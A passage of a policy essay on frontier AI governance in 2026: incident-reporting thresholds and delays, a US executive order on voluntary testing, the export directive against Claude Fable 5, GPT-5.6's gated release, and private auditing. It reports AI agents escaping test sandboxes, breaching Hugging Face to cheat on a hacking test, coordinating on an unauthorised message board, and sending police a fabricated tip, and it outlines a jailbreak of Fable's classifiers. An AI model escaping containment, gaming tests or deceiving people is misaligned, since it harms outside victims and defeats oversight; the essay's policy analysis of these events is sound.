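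These terms do not match those of Wei and Heim. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment and an engineer stops it before it touches anyone else's system. Wei and Heim would call this a near miss, because it could have caused harm. Under the federal practices it would be a full incident, because the agent had already broken a control. Under SB 53 it would probably count as neither. If three offices each used a different one of these definitions, their incident totals could differ enormously even if all three counted correctly.

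The word "uninstructed" also excludes cases in which an attacker plants text that tricks an agent into misbehaving. The agencies treat that agent as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. This exclusion helps people who study how agents depart from their orders on their own. But an organisation that finds an agent in its systems cannot tell at first whether an attacker sent it there, and may have to investigate before it knows how to classify the event.

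Under the practices, developers should first notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and meet any legal duty to report. They may then voluntarily tell CAISSI and an NSA centre about control incidents and near misses. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies want companies to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The article also mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

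NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from a formal notice to a designated authority. The October practices fall between the two. They name the government offices that companies should report to, but companies do not have to report unless another law requires it. The practices may still have some indirect force, because the National Law Review summary predicts that the definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A company that had ignored the practices might then find it harder to convince a court that it had been careful.

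### The delays

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of incidents between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The writer's own count is over 80, but it depends on how he divided long episodes into separate incidents, and his company has an interest in alarming security managers. Even the lower figure is far more than the public had heard of by the middle of July.

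The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, in an environment meant to be isolated. The models reached the internet and then Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that would help them cheat on the test. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

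Anthropic's three breaches also happened during evaluations. The company and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, so machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation. In one case a model released a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems ran it.

The table sets out the timing of these and three other incidents. A dash marks a step with no confirmed date.

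| Event | Discovery | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | By 30 July | — | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini breach, May | — | — | Google confirms it about four months later |
| OpenAI's agents breach Services Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September, after 84 days | By October |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traces it to its own agents on 20 July | Not reportable under SB 53, according to the state | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
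| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, 18 July | After 72 days, about 28 September | — | By October |

OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates of the attack on Hugging Face and its discovery. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* gives the date of OpenAI's disclosure. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure of its three breaches. The delays for the other incidents come from TechRadar.

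An 84-day wait looks terrible beside a 15-day deadline, let alone one of 72 hours. But the deadlines do not start when the event happens. If D is the time to discovery and R is the time the law then allows, a report may legally arrive

D + R

days after the event. The false tip in Philadelphia took 72 days to discover. Had it been reportable, Anthropic would have met California's deadline with a report on day 87 and New York's with a report on day 75. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to three would have brought the news forward by only about a seventh. Similarly, if OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in the second week of September, it could have reported within 72 hours and still have been 84 days late from Australia's point of view.

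In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI reported faster than either law requires, going public one day after it traced the attack to its own agents. It may have had little choice, since Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier. This supports Wei and Heim's advice to collect reports from several kinds of witness. A victim with good security staff can be a better source than the company whose agent caused the damage, but a police force that receives a plausible tip has no obvious reason to suspect that a machine invented it.

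New York's reporting duties did not apply because its law was not yet in force. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California did not consider the attack on Hugging Face serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The attack arguably came under the fourth part of the definition, since the agents got around the controls of their developer, OpenAI. But that part applies only if they deceived OpenAI in doing so and showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. If the year's best-known breach did not qualify, the four others probably did not either, because none is known to have killed or injured anyone.

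The difference between New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day deadline therefore did not matter in 2026. Even a much shorter deadline would not have helped without a lower reporting threshold, and a lower threshold would have helped less if companies still took two months to notice what their agents had done. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

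### No release to block

All five incidents happened while companies were training or testing their models, so requiring approval before release would not have directly prevented them. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Of the plans described earlier, only the halt camp's, which restrict training itself, would have applied early enough.

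Reporting rules limited to products on the market would have missed these incidents too. The state laws cover any frontier model a developer has, released or not, and their reporting forms include a question about whether an incident arose from internal use. New York will also require large developers to submit summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state laws exclude the 2026 cases because their definitions require more harm, not because of the stage at which the harm occurred.

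In a statement on 22 August, OpenAI asked California to fill part of the gap by requiring developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This is a sensible place to start, since developers can't report incidents they haven't detected. However, the proposal as quoted concerns monitoring, and would be of limited use to an agency such as Services Australia unless developers also had to tell the victim.

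Better monitoring would also help the officials who test models before release. If a company took 84 days to report that a model had broken into someone's systems during training, it could give testers 30 days of early access and then release the model before the government learned of the break-in. Testers who knew about such an incident could look for the same behaviour, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra after other models had misbehaved in its July tests.

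### The small harms came first

Supporters of reporting can say that 2026 went roughly as they would hope. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI then tightened the limits on its research environments, extended its monitoring and slowed some training while it checked whether the changes worked. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the legislators behind the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called the case "a warning shot to us all" and urged the companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. The federal practices appeared about three months after the attack, which is quick for three agencies. On this view, society learned from an incident that did little harm and acted on the lesson, without anyone needing permission to release a model.

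The public heard about several smaller breaches only after agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. Anthropic's models had been getting into other organisations' systems since April, Gemini had breached another organisation's systems in May, and OpenAI's own agents had breached the Medicare portal in June. Everyone was supposed to learn from small early harms like these. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach at once and reported it within 72 hours, officials would have known by 21 June, 20 days before the attack on Hugging Face. With a 15-day deadline, they would have known eight days before it. It is uncertain whether they could have done anything useful in that time, but other companies could at least have checked that their test machines were really offline.

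When Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July, it did not yet know that one of its models had sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police 12 days earlier. The company took another two months to find out, even though it was presumably paying closer attention to its agents' conduct by then than ever before.

The counter-argument that worries halt advocates most is that the first severe case may not wait for the lessons of the mild ones. Imagine that companies have ten incidents a month and that one incident in a hundred is severe. If a report led everyone to fix the cause at once, the danger would lie in the incidents that happen before the report arrives. With n such incidents, the chance that at least one is severe is

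1 − 0.99ⁿ.

A delay of 84 days allows 28 more incidents, with about a 25% chance that at least one is severe. The chance falls to about 5% with a 15-day delay and about 1% with a three-day delay. These numbers are invented, and it is far too optimistic to assume that companies fix the cause immediately, since the federal guidance alone took three months. But the example shows why faster reporting is worthwhile even when every incident so far has been minor. If a higher share of incidents were severe, even a three-day delay would be too long.

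The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a report filed 72 hours after its discovery would have been too late to stop it and could only have helped later targets. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. To stop an attack that takes hours, someone has to detect it and cut off the agents while it is happening, as Hugging Face did. A report can lead to an order to stop only if some authority has the power to give one, and no order can recall copies of an open-weight model already in circulation.

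Wei and Heim cite a theory that complex systems will eventually produce severe incidents whatever precautions people take. They use it to argue for incident reporting, because audits before release will not catch everything. The theory is almost as good an argument against relying on reports. If a severe incident is bound to happen, learning from earlier incidents helps only if they resemble it, and nobody has shown that studying an agent that cheated on a hacking test teaches us much about how a model might help someone spread a disease.

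That last kind of harm might also go unnoticed until it was large. Since the requests could pass for ordinary biology questions, doctors would be the first to notice, and they would have no reason to suspect AI. New York's 72-hour reporting period would not start until the developer learned that its model had been involved, which might be long after the outbreak had spread.

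## Whether voluntary testing stays voluntary: the United States in 2026

Even if tests and incident reports are informative, opponents of licensing have a reason to be wary of them. They fear that a government able to test models will come to decide which ones companies may release. Officials who find a danger will be under pressure to act on it, and a company that needs their goodwill may treat a request as an order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, reportedly raised this fear in May 2026, when President Trump was about to sign an order on voluntary testing. Within six weeks the government had forced one American company to withdraw a model and persuaded another to delay one, though it is less clear that the testing programme was the cause.

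### An order that disclaimed licensing

The White House was influencing access to models before there was any order. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that it asked Anthropic that spring not to give more organisations access to Mythos, the model shared under Project Glasswing. Officials feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. No law entitled them to block access, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored them, though doing so would have damaged its relations with the administration. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

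Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, raised the idea of approving models the way the FDA approves drugs. The order Trump was due to sign on 21 May was much milder. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), recounts how the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. Sacks had called the president that morning. Trump told reporters that he did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China.

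He signed a very similar text on 2 June, as Executive Order 14409. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing programme. It has three parts:

- **A classified benchmark.** Agencies develop a secret process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
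- **A voluntary framework.** Developers may ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners.
- **A disclaimer.** Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The May draft had allowed 90 days. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials had wanted 14 and that, apart from the number of days, the signed order is much the same as the draft. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) says the disclaimer was also added in June, but Frazier and Rozenshtein quote it from the leaked draft. The White House had therefore written the disclaimer before Sacks made his call, and it did not reassure him.

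The disclaimer is also limited to what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, so an agency that could already require a licence for something could still do so. The 30-day limit applies only to the period before trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have it before the public does, and no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered.

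At the time, several critics thought the order too weak. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* doubted that it would change much, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI, the American testing centre, examine their models before release. The article in Just Security wanted the review made binding, because developers can decline a voluntary one. It argued that hacking was a good place to start, because whether a software flaw exists and whether a model exploits it are both yes-or-no questions.

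### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block potentially harmful answers about hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would usually reach only something harmless.

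According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, UK AISI and several private organisations helped Anthropic's staff attack these safeguards before the launch. They spent thousands of hours and did not find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrow one. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a directive on the afternoon of 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or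 Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic then tried Amazon's findings on other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

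To get the model back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June Commerce let certain approved partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

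The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with an order that disclaimed preclearance. The approval was also conditional on Anthropic agreeing to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for such a decision and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. A car maker facing a recall has far more protection. The directive has all three features of what Narayanan and Kapoor call an extraordinary intervention.

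### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's directive was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to notify one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

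Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the directive. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The directive went much further than that regulation suggests, because it covered every foreign person anywhere, whatever they used the model for.

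It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

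Commerce could reply that giving a foreign company access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the company can copy the model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with an analogy to software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude that version. If the possibility of reconstruction does not bring that version under the rules, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a transfer of technology.

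In a letter on 18 June, members of the House asked Commerce whether it had followed the notice process that the 2018 law requires (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

Even if the directive was lawful, export control is an awkward basis for licensing. The directive did not prohibit Americans from using Fable, but they lost access because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were American. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality could have continued to serve the Americans while it argued with Commerce about the others.

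### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody can read

A government request was enough to make OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company previewed the model, in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that the government had asked for this, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The request followed concerns at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026). Officials approved customers case by case. The law firm Steptoe says they approved about 20 organisations, with no public list and no way to apply.

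CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. After that, the administration gave permission for the general release on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Terra and Luna were held back as long as Sol, although OpenAI did not consider either an advance on existing models.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
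|---|---|---|
| State of the model | On sale for three days | Ready for release |
| What the government used | A directive backed by penalties | A request |
| Source of the concern | A jailbreak found by Amazon | Two White House offices |
| Access during the restriction | None | About 20 approved organisations |
| Government tests before clearance | CAISI tested the safeguards | CAISI tested the model further |
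| Length of the restriction | 18 days | 13 days |

The Fable directive was closer to a recall followed by an approval. GPT-5.6 is the clearer case of a deployment gate, because OpenAI held back a finished model until officials allowed its release. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had seen Commerce act against a competitor two weeks earlier.

The framework required by the order came too late for either model. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The framework is not classified, although its benchmarks and thresholds are. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026), and apparently also in early December. Outsiders therefore don't know what happens to a company that declines a test or does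 badly in one.

They also know little about how officials have handled later models. The reported White House request in September to keep new models from British testers suggests that American reviews were continuing, but it is unclear whether companies had to wait for those reviews before releasing models to the public.

### Did the testers create the gate?

The opponents' simplest fear is that government testers will find a danger and officials will use the finding to ban the model. Nothing on the public record shows that this happened with Fable. Amazon found the jailbreak. Government testers had examined the safeguards for weeks, and Anthropic still launched the model. The directive relied on the export statute rather than the order, whose benchmark did not exist yet. Anthropic had also worked with government testers for nearly two years without having a release blocked.

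This account has one gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the directive before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI assessed the jailbreak before 12 June and advised Commerce to act, the testers did help create the restriction. Neither Commerce nor CAISI appears to have published such an assessment.

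Testing had a more visible role in ending the restrictions. CAISI tested both models before they were cleared. Without any testers, the administration would have had to trust the companies, keep the models restricted or drop the matter. Having testers makes it easier for officials to restrict a model first and investigate later. To that extent the opponents are right that testing makes a gate practical, though the tests probably also helped to end these restrictions sooner.

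The GPT-5.6 release is closer to what they feared. Under the order, companies can choose to show the government a model first and then let it help choose which partners get the model next. Twenty-four days later, OpenAI followed much the same steps to get permission for a release. It described the preview as a short-term measure while it helped the administration develop the framework. The order contains no penalty for declining to take part, but Kessler later implied one when he told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

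The restriction on Fable also increased the government's capacity to test. In the post announcing the model's return, Anthropic promised to give officials more early access to models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government evaluators, and provide a significant amount of computing power. Anthropic described some of this as a continuation of earlier work, but the rest was new.

### Too few testers and no standard

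Ball thinks the order created de facto licensing, but he also blames the government's lack of expertise. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in late June, he argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Senior officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, although he had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. The rest of the staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis under a stop-work order that barred them even from communicating with other agencies. Ball expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which then had a model waiting.

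The government seems to have lacked expertise when it issued the Fable directive. Anthropic received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, with no written details of the danger. BIS skipped the review by other departments that normally precedes an export licence, because the rules for "is informed" letters do not require one. A competent tester with Amazon's report could have given the same code to an older model and learned, probably within a day, whether the demonstration was specific to Fable. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that a White House without an orderly process would overreach in a crisis.

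But Ball's prediction did not come true. The government cleared Fable within days of his essay and GPT-5.6 within two weeks, a month before finishing its framework. CAISI also ran tests that June, so the stop-work order, if the reports were right, had ended or did not cover all of its work.

More expertise at CAISI would have prevented only restrictions that rested on a mistake. Anthropic itself claimed that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any person. With more experts, CAISI would presumably have confirmed this, which would have strengthened the case for keeping the model from foreigners.

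The government also lacked a standard for settling the dispute over Fable, which was about how much of the model's hacking ability an ordinary user could reach. The order's benchmark measures how well a model can hack. Anthropic is now drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The first measure applies the idea of marginal risk to jailbreaks, and Amazon's technique would score low on it if Anthropic's tests were sound.

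The need for such a scale weakens the Just Security argument for a binding cyber threshold. A model that is very good at hacking can still be reasonably safe to sell if its safeguards hold, so a regulator would have to judge the safeguards too. Success is harder to define for safeguards, since Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak.

### Fear and older powers

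The government might have restricted these models even if it had never planned a testing programme. Officials had been alarmed since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives. The White House made its request about Mythos before the order existed. The export statute was eight years old, and neither of the legal grounds for the Fable directive depended on the order, so Lutnick could have sent the same letter even if Trump had never signed the order.

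Fear also explains the timing. The government already had the testing agreements and the export statute in 2025, but it blocked nothing that year. By June 2026, models had become much better at hacking. Ball doubts much else about the administration's conduct, but attributes its actions to real progress in AI and thinks its security concerns are legitimate.

But fear does not explain why OpenAI's preview followed the order's procedure so closely. The older powers also fit the case poorly, since Commerce had to depart from its own advice on remote access to use them. A more cautious department might have concluded that it had no means of applying pressure.

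On the present evidence, fear and existing law best explain why the government acted against Fable, and it acted so clumsily because it lacked expertise. The order mattered more for GPT-5.6 because it gave officials a ready-made procedure to ask for. If an unpublished CAISI assessment from before 12 June came to light, it would change this judgment more than any other evidence.

### Britain, and America before 2026

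UK AISI has tested models since 2023 without blocking a release, so a government can evidently test models for years without requiring its approval before release. UK AISI also helped test Fable's safeguards, and Britain took no action against the model.

Britain may have lacked the means to stop a release. It has no legal power to halt deployment, as the Commons committee noted, and most of the leading developers are American. A minister alarmed by a test result could do little more than ask the company to wait. The British record therefore shows that testing does not by itself create a power to halt deployment, but it does not show how a government that already had that power would behave.

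The United States before 2026 is a better comparison, because it involves the same companies and the same export law. Government testers there also worked for nearly two years without the government blocking a release. That changed when officials were afraid of a model and willing to stretch a legal power to act on that fear. Britain may come to resemble the United States if Parliament grants a power to halt releases.

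The testing body itself did not block anything in either country. But CAISI and the export-control bureau both belong to the US Commerce Department, so the same secretary could restrict Fable through the bureau and have CAISI test the fix.

### A refusal that nobody has tried

The companies object less to the tests than to how officials made their decisions. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute makes the process transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". It warned that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. OpenAI complained that limited previews keep the best tools from users and developers. Ball, who favors having government-certified private auditors examine the companies, adds that developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release. If that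 period lasts four months, Fable's 18 days offline took up 15% of it.

In Congress, the Democrat Gregory Meeks objected that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expects the government to write more rules for frontier releases, but told the committee that more regulation does not mean more national security. The administration has published few rules while keeping the power to intervene.

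People who thought the order was too weak can also feel vindicated. Its voluntary procedure did not deal with the first model that alarmed the government, and officials turned to compulsion after ten days. A statute could have given them a similar power, but with published criteria and a right of appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider requiring tests before release and examine how the action against Anthropic affects other companies' compliance.

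In the autumn the administration seemed to move the other way. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an agreement of 29 September in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits, an approach the president called "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies set dates for some of these steps on 3 December. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. None of the announced dates concerns government review before release, and Commerce has not said it will give up the power it used in June.

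A testing programme is voluntary only if a company can decline without penalty. No leading American developer is publicly known to have refused since June. If one released a highly capable model without showing it to the government first, and Commerce did nothing, the order's disclaimer would be much more credible.

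## What gives a finding force when no one can block a release

If a company can decline a government test without penalty, it can also ignore the result. Many critics of the American system say that a test without consequences changes nothing, and that testers who depend on the companies' goodwill will be careful not to lose it. In an interview with the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies run their own evaluations or hire outsiders to do it. Opponents of licensing have the opposite worry, that testing will turn into control.

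The usual argument is that customers, courts, insurers and auditors can act on a finding even without a licensing office. They can do so only if they hear about it, and in 2026 the American testing centre told them very little.

### The American centre in 2026

The centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 figure at $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The centre has also lacked steady leadership. Officials dismissed its new head in April, and the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since.

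In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre's joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with the British institute still appeared in July. But in November, three months after the White House declared the order's framework finished, the Associated Press found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money and attention.

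More money alone would not make anyone listen to the centre. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government forced Fable off the market, but to have had little influence on the decision. That makes it less likely that the testers caused the restriction. It also suggests that the critics have understated their case, since the government may have ignored its own testers.

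### Evaluators who work by invitation

The White House accord of 29 September relies on the companies to check themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to keep them from breaking into other systems, and a separate internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor examines both, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord names no common auditor or testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirement, although Trump called it "morally binding". The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

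A company that chooses its own auditor can replace it the next year, and a more ambitious promise has the same weakness. Dario Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch models during training and internal testing, the stage at which the breaches of 2026 happened. But the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit what evaluators see and remove them entirely. METR already worked under a milder limit when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI could block some of its conclusions.

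The value of embedded evaluators depends on their contracts. Evaluators can do much more if they choose what to examine, may warn a public authority without the company's permission, and keep their jobs after a bad finding. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, shows how a law could secure some of these terms. Assessors of the largest developers would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. Their reports would go to the government and the company at the same time. A company could still restrict access for security reasons, but the reports would have to describe any material limit on what the assessors could see.

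### Customers, courts and insurers

The simplest substitute for the power to block a release is to publish test results and let customers, investors and journalists draw their own conclusions, as car buyers do with crash ratings. Narayanan and Kapoor support compulsory disclosure, as does Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, who has written a draft transparency statute. The comparison with cars is imperfect because people who buy a safe car protect mainly themselves, whereas a hospital that suffers an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the developer. The attacker might even prefer the model with the worst rating. Publication also fails if officials can silence the tester, as the American centre's experience shows.

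Liability gives victims a remedy even if they were never customers. Buterin wants to rely heavily on liability, and a published warning would help a plaintiff show that the developer knew of the danger. But a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $500 million, so it has reason to spend only a twentieth of what the danger would justify.

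Insurers can act before anyone is hurt, by charging more for a model with bad results or refusing to cover it. Ball expects that a developer without a respected certificate would struggle to find insurance. The AI Underwriting Company already belongs to the group of organisations he would build on. However, insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, so they may exclude the largest losses. The public would then bear the risk of those losses even if the developer were insured.

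Governments can also buy models only from companies that meet a standard, which Ball also suggests. This needs no power over private sales and works quickly on developers that want federal contracts, but it does nothing about developers that don't want them or about foreign open-weight models that people download for free. Officials can also abuse it, because a buyer as large as the Pentagon can punish a company without banning anything.

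All four substitutes work better if somebody trustworthy has looked inside the company, which is why so many proposals now centre on audits.

### Ball's private auditors

Ball set out his plan in Hyperdimensional in late June, while the government was holding back Fable and GPT-5.6. He would start from the safety frameworks developers already write, which describe how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. State laws require the largest developers to publish these frameworks, and Ball wants a federal law to do the same. But a published framework does not show whether the company follows it, and it reveals little about what happens when a company devotes much of its computing power to having AI build better AI, so Ball would have auditors check both.

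The auditors would be private organisations that the government certifies, much as it licenses accountants. A federal agency or a council of appointed officials would review their applications. Several could operate at once, one specialising in hacking, another in biology and another in AI that improves itself.

He gives several reasons for not making the auditor a public agency. The work requires people who can earn far more than government salaries and large amounts of computing power bought at short notice, and the law often prevents agencies from hiring and buying so flexibly. Auditors will also have to invent new methods, perhaps including continuous audits carried out partly by AI, and he does not associate agencies with such invention. Foreign governments may also trust a private body more than one that follows each American administration's foreign policy. If the European Union accepted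 the private body's audits, American companies would have fewer separate rules to satisfy.

The argument about talent is weaker than it looks, because both government bodies could clearly recruit. Transformer reports that the American centre employs some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on aligning its models. Britain's institute has more than three times as many staff, and developers credit it in their own reports with finding several weaknesses in their models. The American centre lacked money and protection from the White House. Ball's case is stronger here, because officials cannot dismiss the head of a private firm after four days, though they can still withdraw the firm's certificate.

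Ball would have the auditors examine the company rather than each model. Developers produce many models, and some of the most important may never be released. Any threshold based on computing power goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. He also expects that some models will eventually change every day or differ from one user to the next, leaving no fixed model to approve.

Such an auditor only checks whether a company obeys rules it wrote for itself, and Ball accepts that this is a legitimate criticism. He answers that nobody yet knows how to write excellent rules, that the developers are best placed to try, and that auditors who work inside several companies will learn what good practice looks like. Eventually they or an agency could write a common standard. This is plausible if the auditors are strict, but in the meantime a developer might write a vague framework because it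 is easier to obey.

Ball declares both the job he was about to start at OpenAI and his affiliation with Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification.

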